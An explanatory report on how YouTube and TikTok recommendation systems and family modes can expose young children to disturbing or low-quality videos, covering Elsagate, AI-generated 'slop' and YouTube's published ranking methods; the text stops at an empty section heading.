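# Recommendation algorithms and unsuitable videos for children

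## The feeds, the family modes and the videos in question

Video platforms such as YouTube and TikTok use recommender systems, software that picks and orders most of the videos on a viewer's screen. The software learns from engagement signals, which are records of viewer behaviour such as clicks, minutes watched and likes. It sometimes offers young children frightening, gory or sexual videos, even in products that the platforms market as safe for families. The problem became widely known in 2017, when journalists described violent imitations of popular cartoons on YouTube and in its children's app. Most of the research since then concerns YouTube, with less on TikTok and Instagram.

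### A viewing session, choice by choice

Suppose a four-year-old asks for a cartoon about a pig. The parent opens the ordinary YouTube app on a tablet, signed in to their own account, and searches for one. The choice of app and account has the largest effect, and the parent has made it before searching, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice. YouTube's software ranks the results, and the child, who probably cannot read the titles, taps the picture that looks best.

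While the first video plays, the platform shows a list of suggestions beside or below the player. YouTube calls these sidebar recommendations "Up next". The child can tap one, but if the child does nothing, a feature called autoplay starts the next recommended video. A parent can intervene only beforehand, through the settings. On accounts and profiles for children, YouTube lets the parent disable autoplay so that the child cannot turn it back on.

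The child may also end up in Shorts, YouTube's endless vertical feed of short videos. Each swipe starts another video chosen by the platform, with no list to pick from, so the child can reject a video only after it begins to play.

Much of what a child does also shapes later suggestions. YouTube's children's app recommends videos based on what the child has watched or searched for, unless a parent pauses the history. On a parent's own account, the history mixes an adult's habits with a four-year-old's, so the recommendations draw on both.

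Parents have less influence over what a child watches as the session goes on. The search words determine the first screen of results, but after half an hour of autoplay the platform may have picked every video except the first. A parent who checks only that first video will therefore miss most of what the child sees.

### The family modes in late 2026

A family mode is any product or setting that promises content suited to children. These modes differ in how many videos they draw on and how much of the selection they leave to software.

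**YouTube Kids** is a separate app for children up to 12. YouTube's *A decade of building for teens and families* (2026) calls it a "walled garden" with a curated library, but on its help pages YouTube tells parents that automated systems select the app's millions of videos from YouTube as a whole and that staff cannot review them all. Parents choose between Preschool (4 and under), Younger (5–8) and Older (9–12), and each setting includes everything in the ones for younger children.

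The YouTube Kids app recommends videos, and autoplay runs unless it is off in the settings. Human reviewers do not check everything the app recommends. A parent can switch off search, which limits the child to channels that YouTube Kids has verified. But according to the same help page, recommended videos appear whether search is on or off and "always draw from the complete set of videos" in the app. YouTube does not explain how this fits with the limit to verified channels, so a parent could reasonably conclude either that the limit covers recommendations or that it does not.

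The app also has a much stricter setting, "Approved content only", which works as an allowlist: only videos and channels approved by the parent, rather than by a filter, can appear. The child cannot search, and YouTube draws recommendations only from what the parent has approved. The parent may not have watched all of it, though, because YouTube also lets parents approve whole channels and collections put together by its own teams or partners. A parent who approves a channel is trusting its owner with every video on it.

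**Supervised accounts** give a child under 13 a parent-managed version of the main YouTube site. YouTube's *Understand your choices as a family* describes the pool of videos as larger than that of YouTube Kids. Parents can block channels but cannot handpick videos. They choose one of three levels, which the help pages call Explore, Explore more and Most of YouTube. YouTube's family page now uses the names Older Kids, Teens and Older Teens, apparently for the same three levels. YouTube is still extending these accounts to new countries. They reached the Middle East and Türkiye in July, according to Arab News' *YouTube rolls out supervised children's accounts to MENA and Turkiye* (2026).

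Supervised accounts include recommendations, autoplay and the Shorts feed. Autoplay is off by default for users under 18, and parents can disable it. Since March 2026, YouTube has let parents set the daily time limit for Shorts to zero.

The lowest supervised level roughly matches content ratings for viewers aged nine and over, so none of the three supervised levels suits a four-year-old. YouTube's policies for YouTube Kids and for supervised accounts show how much the settings differ in the videos they deliberately allow.

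| Setting | Intended age | Violence it may include | Romance and sex it may include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preschool | 4 and under | None, and nothing scary, in scripted or animated videos | Holding hands, a kiss on the cheek |
| Younger | 5–8 | Slapstick cartoon violence; mild violence in educational history videos | A quick kiss on the mouth |
| Older | 9–12 | Non-graphic violence of the kind common in games, shows and films | Dating, a first kiss; education about puberty |
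| Explore | 9+ | Non-graphic violence in cartoons, games, shows and films | Mild displays of affection; education about puberty |
| Explore more | 13+ | Fleeting graphic violence in games, shows and films | Non-explicit accounts of sexual experiences |
| Most of YouTube | Older teens | Almost anything not marked 18+ | Almost anything not marked 18+ |

A cartoon fight that is acceptable under Older would be a filter failure under Preschool, so any figure for how many inappropriate videos a mode lets through depends on the child's age.

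**Restricted Mode** is a filter for the main YouTube site, available since 2010 and off by default. Any viewer can turn it on, but YouTube describes its users as a small group, chiefly libraries, schools and other public institutions. It hides videos that automated checks have filtered out or that are age-restricted, and leaves the rest of YouTube available. YouTube lists only comments as missing, so recommendations and autoplay presumably work as usual with the remaining videos. When a viewer reports a video, staff first check it against YouTube's general rules, and it disappears from Restricted Mode if they decide to age-restrict it.

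**TikTok's Kids Mode**, which TikTok has called "TikTok for Younger Users" and the "Under 13 Experience", exists only in the United States. According to TikTok (2021), the app asks each new user for a birth date and sends anyone under 13 to this mode. The company's terms, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *TikTok Terms of Service*, bar these children from the rest of the platform. Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media for families, points out that a child who enters a false date gets the full app.

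*When Kids Mode Isn't For Kids* (Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed description of the mode from outside TikTok. A child sees a "For You" feed of videos that TikTok says it curates with a third-party service, and can only like or report each one. There is no commenting or messaging, and the researchers found no meaningful parental controls. There is also no search or list of suggestions, so children can't choose which videos appear. The feed seems to draw on a small stock of videos. Across 19 test accounts, the researchers logged 1,471 showings but only 485 different videos, 201 of which TikTok had filed under "Nature". Accounts registered as aged 3, 7 and 11 received much the same material. The researchers did not test whether a child's likes change the feed.

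### The made-for-kids label

"Made for kids" on YouTube is a legal category that came out of a privacy case, though parents may mistake it for a seal of approval.

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services directed at children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting most kinds of personal data. In September 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, announced a settlement with YouTube and its owner, Google. The FTC's *Google and YouTube Will Pay Record $170 Million for Alleged Violations* (2019) states that the companies agreed to pay $136 million to the FTC and $34 million to New York over allegations that YouTube had collected children's data without parental consent. The FTC also alleged that YouTube had shown targeted advertisements on channels it knew were for children, while telling one advertising company that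 it had no users under 13.

The settlement required YouTube to give channel owners a way to identify their child-directed content, which they do with the made-for-kids label. YouTube can also apply the label itself. Under COPPA, whether a video is directed at children depends on factors such as animated characters, activities that appeal to children and child celebrities. YouTube may not place targeted advertisements on labelled videos, and it also removes features such as comments from them.

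That test does not cover whether the video is fit for a child to watch. A crude cartoon in which a familiar character is stabbed may well qualify because it has animated characters, while a gentle film about otters may not. Figueira and colleagues labelled each of their 485 TikTok videos by hand, once for whether it was child-directed in COPPA's sense and once for whether it was inappropriate for children. They judged 401, or 83%, not to be child-directed, but only nine of the 485 to be inappropriate, and none of those nine was child-directed. The researchers see the 83% as a fault in itself, because bored children may lie about their age to reach the ordinary app. That is plausible, but they did not observe any children, and the figure is not a measure of harm.

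Privacy law also led to Kids Mode. Common Sense Media traces it to a separate FTC settlement with TikTok in 2019, and TikTok (2019) presented it as following FTC guidance for apps with a mixed audience. In August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $400 million to end a federal lawsuit, according to The Hacker News' *TikTok Agrees to $400 Million Settlement in U.S. Child Privacy Lawsuit* (2026). The government had accused the company of knowingly letting children under 13 open accounts and of unlawfully collecting data from those in Kids Mode. TikTok had disputed many of the claims. These cases have changed what platforms may record about children and which advertisements they may show them, but have not set a standard for the videos.

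### Three classes of unsuitable video

In this report, an inappropriate video is one that is unsuitable for the child who sees it, whatever audience it was made for. The term covers three quite different kinds of video, which public debate often fails to distinguish.

Adult videos that reach children are the most straightforward case. A compilation of the goriest moments from a horror film has a legitimate audience, and the failure is that children are shown it. YouTube's main tool is the age restriction. According to YouTube's *Age-restricted content*, this hides such videos from users under 18 and from anyone signed out. The tool depends on knowing who is watching. In the United States, YouTube also uses searches, viewing and the age of the account to estimate whether a user is over 18, but a four-year-old using a parent's tablet is likely to pass as the parent. The restriction also does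 not cover the many videos that are acceptable for a 14-year-old but terrifying for a toddler.

Disturbing videos are aimed at young children. The typical case is a violent or sexual imitation of a well-known cartoon, with the colours, music and characters that make a small child tap on it. These videos have no proper audience on YouTube, which states in *Kids & Teens* that it forbids content that targets "young minors and families" but contains sexual, violent or obscene themes. When one reaches a child, YouTube has failed to recognise a video that should not have been on the site. The made-for-kids label doesn't help identify such videos, since any uploader, honest or cynical, could apply it.

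Low-quality videos may string together unrelated nursery themes under a title stuffed with search terms, or show a child unwrapping one toy after another, without any gore or sexual content. YouTube bars deceptive, sensational and clickbait videos from YouTube Kids, along with videos about accumulating products. On the main site, the company says it instead uses its quality principles for children's content to rank better videos higher in recommendations. Reasonable parents will disagree about which videos are poor enough to exclude, since the decision is a matter of taste as much as safety. A study that counts low-quality videos as inappropriate will report a far larger problem than one that counts only gore and sexual content, even if both reviewed the same videos.

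### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Researchers and journalists have studied the problem with several methods, which answer different questions. A case report can establish that a certain video reached a certain app, but not how often that happens. The platforms' own documents and engineering papers are the best sources on what the software is built to favour, though any company's account of itself calls for caution. Researchers use theoretical models to examine whether ranking by engagement could push unsuitable videos upward even if nobody intends it. Tests of detection software measure how many bad videos a filter catches and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. Audits record what the platform recommends to accounts that imitate a viewer, so researchers can compare settings under controlled conditions. Only studies of real children, through viewing records, surveys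 or experiments, can show how often children see these videos and what happens when they do.

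## Case reports, from the 2017 scandal to AI-generated videos

The earliest evidence was individual videos found by parents, journalists and other YouTubers. In 2017 these finds grew into a scandal known as Elsagate, after Elsa from Disney's *Frozen*. The name refers to videos that put familiar children's characters, usually without permission, into violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing scenes. People also came to use it for channels that filmed real children in distress, and the figures have been unclear ever since because they mix the two.

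### Costumes and imitators, 2014 to 2016

The first of these channels were more strange than frightening. In Tubefilter's *YouTube’s Latest Bizarre Trend Has Adults Dressing Up In Spider-Man And Elsa* (2017), one of the people behind Webs & Tiaras, the most popular channel of the kind, explained how it began. Eric, who gave only his first name, described the makers as a group of friends in Canada. In 2014 they opened a channel called Toy Monster and filmed skits with toys and action figures. The next summer they noticed a few channels where people dressed up as superheroes, and they switched to costumes too.

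Webs & Tiaras followed in 2016. Adults dressed as Spider-Man, Elsa and the Joker acted out surreal stories to music, without dialogue, so children anywhere could understand them. Within weeks it was one of the five most-viewed channels on YouTube, with more than 100 million views a week.

Figures like these attracted imitators. Davey Orgill, who already ran a family video channel, saw how many views the format was getting and ordered costumes. Three weeks later his new channel was getting 20 million views in 48 hours, and he told Tubefilter that he had started making a lot of money.

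Other imitators made sexual versions. The Awl's *The Ballad Of Elsa And Spiderman* describes the channel ToyFamily, whose thumbnails had the usual bright colours and costumes but showed Elsa in her underwear. According to the article, such videos appeared as suggestions beside related material.

It is hard to tell how many children watched the videos. Tubefilter found that a few of the sexual videos had passed a million views while most had only tens of thousands, and it suggested that a different audience might be watching. The Awl repeats a claim that one such channel drew 80 million views in a month. Both could be right, since they cover different channels, but neither figure includes the viewers' ages.

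### Were the view counts real?

Ethan and Hila Klein, who run the YouTube commentary channel h3h3Productions, suspected that Webs & Tiaras was inflating its view counts with bots, programs that play videos automatically. Fake views would make the channel look popular and bring in more advertising money. The Kleins had some grounds for suspicion, since Webs & Tiaras usually hid its likes and dislikes, and videos with millions of views had only a few hundred comments, most of them gibberish.

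Small children could account for much of this. They replay videos many times, rarely write comments, and bang on keyboards, which is how the makers explained the gibberish. Eric denied ever using bots. Tubefilter concluded that the suspicions had "largely been debunked", which was too generous because it had little evidence beyond the makers' word. But nobody has substantiated the accusation either.

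Toy Monster also said in its defence that most of its views came from suggested videos rather than from subscribers. If so, YouTube's recommendations had produced much of the view count, and a huge count doesn't prove that the videos were popular before YouTube recommended them. Outsiders couldn't check the claim because they had no access to the channel's traffic records.

### From one fake dentist to a scandal

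The problem reached the mainstream press in March 2017. BBC News' *The disturbing YouTube videos that are tricking children* (2017) opens with the journalist Laura June, whose three-year-old daughter was watching what looked like an episode of Peppa Pig. In the video, Peppa screamed as a dentist with a huge syringe pulled out her teeth. The drawing was crude, but good enough to convince the girl that this was the real Peppa.

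BBC reporters then found hundreds of similar videos with characters from *Frozen*, the Minions films, Thomas the Tank Engine and other series. They noted that some were parodies plainly meant for adults, and others were unauthorised copies that raised more concern about copyright than about children. But many were both disturbing and easy for a child to mistake for the real cartoon. One channel with more than 5 billion views had videos with titles such as "BLOODY ELSA: Frozen Elsa's Arm is Broken by Spiderman".

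YouTube replied that its staff reviewed flagged videos around the clock and removed unsuitable ones from the children's app within hours. It also advised parents to turn off search. Several of the channels the BBC had pointed out then disappeared. This system depends on somebody seeing a video and reporting it, and in a children's app the first viewer may well be too young to report it.

Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who studies children's safety online, told BBC News that parents could legitimately expect something called Peppa Pig to be Peppa Pig. She wanted children to be protected from such material, but did not want YouTube to police it for everybody, because much of it was satire or otherwise covered by freedom of expression.

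On 4 November The New York Times reported that disturbing videos were also getting into YouTube Kids. In its example, recounted by GBH (2017), a mother found her three-year-old son watching "PAW Patrol Babies Pretend to Die Suicide by Annabelle Hypnotized". Business Insider's *YouTube is reportedly pointing kids to thousands of disturbing, violent, and inappropriate* reports that parents had found others in the app, including one in which cartoon characters died in a car crash and one of a real child who appeared to be bleeding. The Times also traced a channel of counterfeit cartoons to a business in Ho Chi Minh City, where a man said about 100 people worked on the videos.

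Two days later, the artist and writer James Bridle generalized from the reports in an essay, *Something is wrong on the internet*, which alleged that people and software together were using YouTube to frighten children "automatically and at scale". The essay spread widely. In it, Bridle rejected YouTube's assurance that such videos were extremely rare and quickly removed, writing that the growing number of news stories and parents' posts had disproved it.

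Readers cannot tell from news stories how common disturbing videos were on YouTube Kids. Business Insider put the app's audience at more than 11 million viewers a week. If one viewer in 10,000 met a disturbing video in a given week, even that low rate would produce about 1,100 cases a week, enough for a steady supply of stories. The same stories would also have appeared if the rate had been a hundred times higher. To tell the two rates apart, researchers need a sample of videos that were not chosen for being disturbing.

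### Bridle's account of how the videos came about

Most of Bridle's essay is about why anyone would make such videos. Bridle's explanation begins with the loss of a trusted source. A parent who put on Peppa Pig on television got a programme that its producers had checked. On YouTube, any uploader can use the name, and a search for it lists the official episodes alongside copies that look much like them.

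Uploaders compete for places in that list, in the sidebar and in autoplay, and they do so by packing titles with whatever is currently popular. Bridle calls the result "word salad". One animated video had the title "BURIED ALIVE Outdoor Playground Finger Family Song Nursery Rhymes Animation Education Learning Video". ("Finger Family" is a nursery song that thousands of channels had copied.)

A popular video earns advertising money and shows other uploaders what to imitate. They combine its keywords, pictures and plots with elements of other popular videos, then do the same with whichever new videos succeed. After enough rounds, a nursery rhyme can end up in a video of someone being buried alive, even though no one set out to frighten a child. Bridle compares this to a seller whose software filled in T-shirt text from an unchecked list of verbs, and who ended up offering shirts with slogans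 recommending rape.

The videos were also cheap to make. A friend of Bridle's who worked in digital video thought that a studio of about half a dozen people could produce such animations in bulk by reusing ready-made character models and recorded movements, and that children would accept a lower standard of animation than adults. Longer videos seemed to earn more. People as well as software made videos to match the keywords. Bridle's later article, *How Peppa Pig became a video nightmare for children*, described families and performers across the world acting out the "insane demands" of recommendation algorithms.

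The titles are good evidence for the part of this argument about production. Nobody would write them for a human reader, so the uploaders must have believed that YouTube's software would respond to them. It is much less clear whether the software rewarded the disturbing elements. Bridle's best-documented examples came from search. One ranked highly for "finger family" in a private browser window, and the violent dentist cartoon was on the first page for "peppa pig dentist". The channel behind the first example had 170 subscribers and very few views. Bridle answered that thousands of such channels add up. That is a fair point about supply, but a channel with hardly any views is a poor example of recommendations bringing videos to children.

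Other accounts have the same gap. The BBC does not explain how the dentist video reached Laura June's daughter. According to The Conversation, parents say the worrying videos often appear among the suggested ones, and they are well placed to notice. But showing that ranking caused a child to see a video would require knowing what the same child would have seen under a different ranking, and parents can see only what appeared on the screen.

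### What YouTube removed in November 2017

YouTube's first step, announced in June 2017, was to remove advertisements from videos that showed family characters behaving violently or offensively, even as a joke. By 22 November it had done so for 3.5 million videos, according to a post by one of its vice presidents, *5 ways we’re toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* (Wright, 2017). Wright also announced a rule that would restrict videos with family characters and mature themes to signed-in adults.

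By then YouTube had also begun to close channels, including Toy Freaks, one of its most popular, with more than 8 million subscribers. The channel starred the two young daughters of Greg Chism, an American. In *YouTube Has Deleted Hundreds Of Thousands Of Disturbing Kids' Videos*, Montgomery describes scenes in which the girls screamed with fear, spat up food and wet themselves. The authorities investigated but brought no charges.

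YouTube had given Toy Freaks a verified badge, so the channel does not fit the picture of anonymous uploaders slipping past a filter. Chism later told the journalist Jon Ronson that the company had enrolled him in an online course, assigned him an adviser and encouraged the kinds of videos and titles that made the channel successful. He has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but if he is right, YouTube's own advice encouraged the kind of videos that Bridle blamed on its software.

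Meanwhile, large advertisers, including Adidas, Mars and Hewlett-Packard, had suspended their spending on YouTube. On 27 November, YouTube said that within a week it had terminated more than 270 accounts, removed over 150,000 videos and turned off comments on more than 625,000 videos that child predators had targeted. It said it had also removed advertisements from nearly 2 million videos and over 50,000 channels "masquerading as family-friendly ...".

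These figures don't measure the size of Elsagate, though they are often read that way. Montgomery ties the 150,000 removals to videos of real children in revealing clothes, in distress or in abusive situations, and 9to5Google likewise reports them as YouTube's response to sexualised videos of children. But *Dear YouTube family creator community*, by YouTube's head of family content (Ducard, 2017), describes the same removals as action against videos that pose as suitable for families. The total evidently covers both, and YouTube did not publish a breakdown. The nearly 2 million videos lost their advertisements but stayed on the site. Their number gives some indication of how much money was at stake, but little of what children saw.

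Ducard also admitted that some of the material had appeared in YouTube Kids. He wrote that it was only "a small amount" but gave no figure.

### Later finds, inside and outside the children's app

Within months of the removals, BBC Newsround, a news programme for children, found more unsuitable videos in YouTube Kids. According to Sophos, they included characters from *Paw Patrol* screaming on a burning plane and instructions for sharpening knives, and YouTube apologised again.

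In March 2018 Business Insider found conspiracy theory videos on YouTube Kids. YouTube removed the ones the reporters had pointed out, but many similar videos remained available, according to Fortune (2018). The company said in its defence that the videos had averaged just over 100 views each in the app. If that is accurate, hardly any children had watched them, and high view counts in the app cannot fully explain which videos get in.

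The next reports concerned YouTube's main site. In March 2021, *Wired* magazine described dozens of grotesque animations aimed at fans of the games *Minecraft* and *Among Us*, which YouTube was featuring on its topic and hashtag pages. The magazine noted that none of the videos was on YouTube Kids and that much of the shocking material was only in the thumbnails, and it did not consider the videos a direct repeat of Elsagate.

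Newsweek (2022) later reported on cartoons that used characters from horror games popular with children, such as *Five Nights at Freddy's* and *Poppy Playtime*. Some showed murder, school shootings or date-rape drugs. YouTube replied that nobody had found these videos in YouTube Kids, the product it recommends for children under 13. Livingstone did not think this was enough, because children could still reach the videos on the main site, which was poor at moderating and labelling videos and at keeping young children away from those meant for older viewers.

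Livingstone's argument is stronger than YouTube's. YouTube's reply would be enough if young children stayed in the children's app, but many watch on a parent's account. YouTube also had not age-restricted the videos that Newsweek described, although it says it typically restricts cartoons with violent or sexual themes when viewers could mistake them for family content.

### AI-generated videos

Generative AI has since made videos like these far cheaper to produce. In May 2025, Android Authority's *Cats, Minions, and body horror* described AI-generated cartoons that placed cute characters in nightmarish situations, much like the disturbing videos of 2017. The public argument in 2026, however, has mostly been about "AI slop", mass-produced AI videos that are often meaningless and sometimes bizarre, but rarely gory or sexual.

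The New York Times published the best-known investigation of these videos in February 2026. The Star also ran the text as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*. Over several weeks, the reporters watched videos from popular children's channels, such as CoComelon, Bluey and Ms Rachel, and then scrolled through the Shorts YouTube recommended, 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 recommended videos. In one, an animated horse with two arms and four legs hatched from an egg during "Old MacDonald Had a Farm". Many of the channels called themselves educational.

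To identify AI-generated material, the reporters checked for YouTube's own label, looked for visual errors and used detection software. In one 15-minute session after a CoComelon video of "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals.

The 40% figure comes from a single session. The Times gave no percentage for all 1,000 or more videos, and did not say how many sessions it ran or whether this one was typical. If the clips averaged half a minute, the session included about 30, and 40% would be about 12. Reporters also have reason to describe their most striking session. The figure counts all videos with AI visuals, whether or not they contained anything that would upset a child.

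Many retellings omit these limits. At a panel recorded in the Brookings Institution's *Behind the Screen* (2026), Rachel Franz of the children's advocacy group Fairplay said that 40% of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI-generated content, as if this were a general rate. The OECD's *YouTube's AI Algorithms Flood Children’s Feeds with Harmful AI-Generated Videos*, an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, treats harm to children as having already happened. The Times quoted experts who worried about such harm, but it did not measure any.

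The investigation is stronger on how the videos are made and paid for. Many of the channels were largely anonymous, but one creator, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan named Syeda Jaria Hassan, agreed to talk. She said that making AI videos for children had become her full-time job, and that she was following television and other YouTube channels in relying on visual effects. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan whom the Times consulted, told the Brookings Institution panel that some YouTubers teach others to produce videos in bulk until one becomes popular. She added that makers use whatever is trending, such as the Olympics, in the hope of appearing in more feeds. Bridle described a very similar method in 2017, but it no longer requires a studio.

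The Times also interviewed Allison Sims, who used to play Ms Rachel videos for her two-year-old on her own YouTube account while she made dinner. The girl worked out how to scroll through Shorts. Sims later found several disturbing ones in the watch history and deleted the app.

When the Times sent YouTube five channels as examples, the company suspended all five from its Partner Program, so they could no longer earn advertising revenue or appear on YouTube Kids. The reporters also sent three realistic-looking AI videos they had found on YouTube Kids, and YouTube removed them from the app. The company pointed out that it requires creators to disclose realistic AI content, but that rule does not cover animation, which is what most small children watch.

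On 1 April 2026 more than 200 organisations and experts, led by Fairplay, called for much broader action in an open letter to the heads of YouTube and Google. The signatories included the American Federation of Teachers and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Gioino (2026), in *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids*, lists their demands:

- a clear label on all AI-generated videos on YouTube;
- a ban on them in YouTube Kids, and on AI-generated "made for kids" videos on the main site;
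- no recommendations of AI-generated videos to anyone under 18;
- a setting that lets parents control whether AI-generated videos appear;
- an end to investment in AI-generated videos for children, including Google's stake in the animation studio Animaj.

Much of the letter's case is about money, and Fairplay put the annual revenue of the top AI slop channels for children at more than $4.25 million. Franz also complained that YouTube acts mainly against channels that get press coverage. Events since 2017 partly support her, as YouTube took down examples sent in by the BBC, Business Insider and the Times. By contrast, she said, YouTube removed 150,000 videos after Elsagate, which proved that it can act on a large scale. It can, but many of those videos were of real children, so removing them was a different task from removing nonsensical animation.

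Gioino writes that the Times had found AI slop throughout YouTube Kids, which overstates a report based mainly on Shorts and three examples from the app. YouTube replied to the letter that it limits AI-generated content in YouTube Kids to "a small set of high-quality channels" and that parents can block channels. It said it was also developing AI labels for the app, but it gave no date and did not name the approved channels. If the limit already applied in February, the three videos that YouTube removed either got into the app despite it or came from an approved channel.

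## How YouTube says it chooses the next video

According to its announcements, help pages and engineering papers, YouTube has not simply recommended whatever has the most views since March 2012, though people often explain cases like these that way. Popularity still affects what YouTube offers a child, but less directly.

### From views to minutes

Cristos Goodrow, YouTube's vice president of engineering, writes in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that in 2008 the company ranked videos by view count on a single "Trending" page. Few people watched the videos listed there, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites.

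A machine-learning system followed in 2011. Goodrow told Shubhi Tandon of *Businessworld* that its objective was to maximise the number of views. Ranking by view count gives everyone the same list, with the most-played video at the top, while a system that maximises views can put an obscure video first if the viewer seems likely to click on it. Both methods count a click as a success, whatever the viewer does next.

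Goodrow's team saw the drawback of counting views in a session where someone wanted to watch a boxing match. The thumbnail of the top result suggested it was the fight, but the video showed a person talking about it. The viewer clicked on four videos before finding the match. Each click counted as a view, so a frustrating session scored higher on YouTube's measure than one in which the viewer found the fight at once.

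In March 2012, YouTube announced in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* that watch time would become the leading indicator for choosing the suggestions beside the player, although clicks would still count. Until then, the company explained, suggestions had depended on how many clicks videos received, which it compared to recommending a television show because many people had briefly flipped to it. Views fell by almost 20% in a day, according to Tandon, but YouTube later recorded its second-largest increase in watch time.

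Webs & Tiaras, a costume channel that became one of YouTube's most viewed, opened in 2016, four years after YouTube stopped ranking videos by views. Ranking by views therefore cannot explain its rise. YouTube had also warned creators in 2012 that it would show videos less prominently if they failed to hold viewers, which would affect their view counts.

### Surveys, likes and demotions

YouTube later decided that not all watch time was equally valuable. Goodrow gives the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. The company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only videos with four or five stars towards "valued watchtime". Most people never answer, so YouTube trained a model to predict how each viewer would have rated a video. It tests the model on answers it held back from training. A preschooler is unlikely to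 fill in a survey, so any predicted rating for that child must be based largely on other people's answers.

Likes, dislikes and shares count too, and their weight varies from viewer to viewer. If someone shares everything, even videos they rate poorly, the software gives their shares little weight. A YouTube information sheet groups the main signals as follows.

| Group | What YouTube lists |
|---|---|
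| Appeal | How often viewers click on the video when YouTube recommends it; feedback in the app |
| Engagement | Average time spent on the video |
| Satisfaction | Likes, dislikes and survey answers |
| Personal activity | Watch history, search history and subscriptions |
| Context | Location, language and time of day |
| Responsibility | Reduced recommendations for "borderline" videos and harmful misinformation |

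On its current *Recommendations* page, YouTube adds the reputation and quality of the channel.

The responsibility signals can overrule the others. Goodrow explained the method on the Lex Fridman Podcast. People first decide which videos in a sample are misinformation or close to breaking the rules, and YouTube then uses their decisions to train software that classifies billions more. According to his blog post, the first such measure came in 2011, when YouTube built classifiers to keep racy or violent videos out of recommendations. In 2015 it demoted sensational tabloid videos, and in 2016 it began removing videos from recommendations if they were likely to show minors in risky situations.

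Goodrow reports that demoting tabloid videos raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months, and that measures against borderline videos in 2019 cut the watch time those videos got from recommendations in the United States by 70%. The post has no such figure for videos unsuitable for children.

### The two-stage system of 2016

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, is the most detailed account of the software from the Elsagate years. YouTube has since changed much of the system, but later papers still divide it into candidate generation and ranking.

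**Candidate generation** narrows millions of videos to a few hundred. YouTube has tens of milliseconds to respond, too little time to examine every video closely. The software therefore represents each video as a list of 256 numbers, which it learns from viewing records, so that videos with similar audiences tend to get similar lists. It computes a list of the same kind for the viewer from up to 50 recent videos and 50 recent searches, along with details such as location, device, age and gender. It averages the lists for the recent videos, so a shared tablet mixes a parent's habits with a child's.

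The model then estimates the probability that the viewer's next video will be video *i*:

P(video i) = exp(vᵢ · u) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ · u)

Here *u* is the viewer's list of numbers and *vᵢ* is the video's. The product vᵢ · u is larger when the two match well, and dividing by the sum over all videos makes the probabilities add up to one. The videos that match best become the candidates.

The engineers trained this model on viewing from across YouTube, including videos embedded on other websites. They treated a completed video as a positive example because they had too few likes and survey answers. They took a fixed number of examples from each user so that very active viewers would not dominate. A toddler who replays one song all afternoon may raise its view count, but the household gets no more weight in training than any other.

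**Ranking** puts the few hundred candidates in order, using more information about each video and about the viewer's past behaviour. The aim is to predict how long the person will watch if YouTube shows them the video. Ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, would estimate the odds of a click, which is the number of clicked showings divided by the number of unclicked ones. Covington and colleagues changed the weights. Each clicked showing counts for as many units as the time watched, and each unclicked showing counts as one. The odds then become

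odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k)

where *N* is the number of showings, *k* is the number of clicks and each *T* is the time watched after one click. When clicks are rare, N − k is close to N, so the odds come close to the average watch time per showing. To score a new candidate, the software takes the exponential of the model's output, which gives these odds, and sorts the videos by the result.

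Two invented videos show the effect. One has a misleading thumbnail, like those in the boxing search, and the other an honest one.

| | Misleading thumbnail | Honest thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| Showings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 200 | 50 |
| Minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 4 |
| Share of showings clicked | 20% | 5% |
| Average minutes per showing | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Odds from the formula | 100 / 800 = 0.125 | 200 / 950 ≈ 0.21 |

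Ranking by clicks would put the misleading video first, but the weighted model puts the honest one first. The model somewhat overestimates the misleading video's expected watch time because clicks on it are not rare. The formula does not include total past views. A minute of viewing counts the same whether the child is delighted or too frightened to look away, which is one reason the objective can fail for young viewers.

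### Several goals at once

By 2019 YouTube was ranking videos by more than watch time. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes the software behind the "Up next" list. The software uses several methods to find candidate videos. One finds videos on the same topic as the current video, another finds videos that people often watch together with it, and another uses the viewer's history. For each candidate, a ranking model then predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals.

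The software combines the predictions into a single score through what the paper calls "weighted multiplication". One plausible form is

score = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × p₃^w₃ × …

where each *p* is a prediction and each *w* is its weight. Engineers set the weights by hand to get the best results on engagement and satisfaction together. How much watch time YouTube will give up for a better rating is therefore a decision by its staff, and the paper does not disclose the weights.

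Predicting such different behaviours with one network can make each prediction worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the network several smaller parts, called experts, and let each prediction use them to different degrees. In a live test, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey satisfaction by 3.07% over a simpler baseline. An ordinary network of the same complexity raised them by 0.1% and 1.89%.

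The paper also deals with a feedback loop. People tend to click on videos near the top of a list, even when better ones are further down. A model trained on those clicks will treat the top videos as the best and put them at the top again. To correct for this, the engineers added a small side network that estimates the effect of position:

log-odds of a click = usefulness to this viewer + effect of position on this device

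In training, the model learns one term for a video's usefulness and another for its position. When it ranks new candidates, it treats the position as missing, so usefulness alone should determine the order. This correction raised engagement by 0.24% in a live test, while two other methods had almost no effect.

However, it covers only position. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that other biases remain, some of them unknown. They also do not discuss autoplay, which starts the next video without a click.

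More recent evidence from outside the company suggests that placement still matters. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that YouTube's ordering predicted which video a person went on to watch, but ranked a nearly identical video, just as similar to the person's history, no better than chance. The researchers conclude that YouTube relies on something other than content similarity, and that its earlier placement of the watched video may partly explain the result.

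### Language models since 2025

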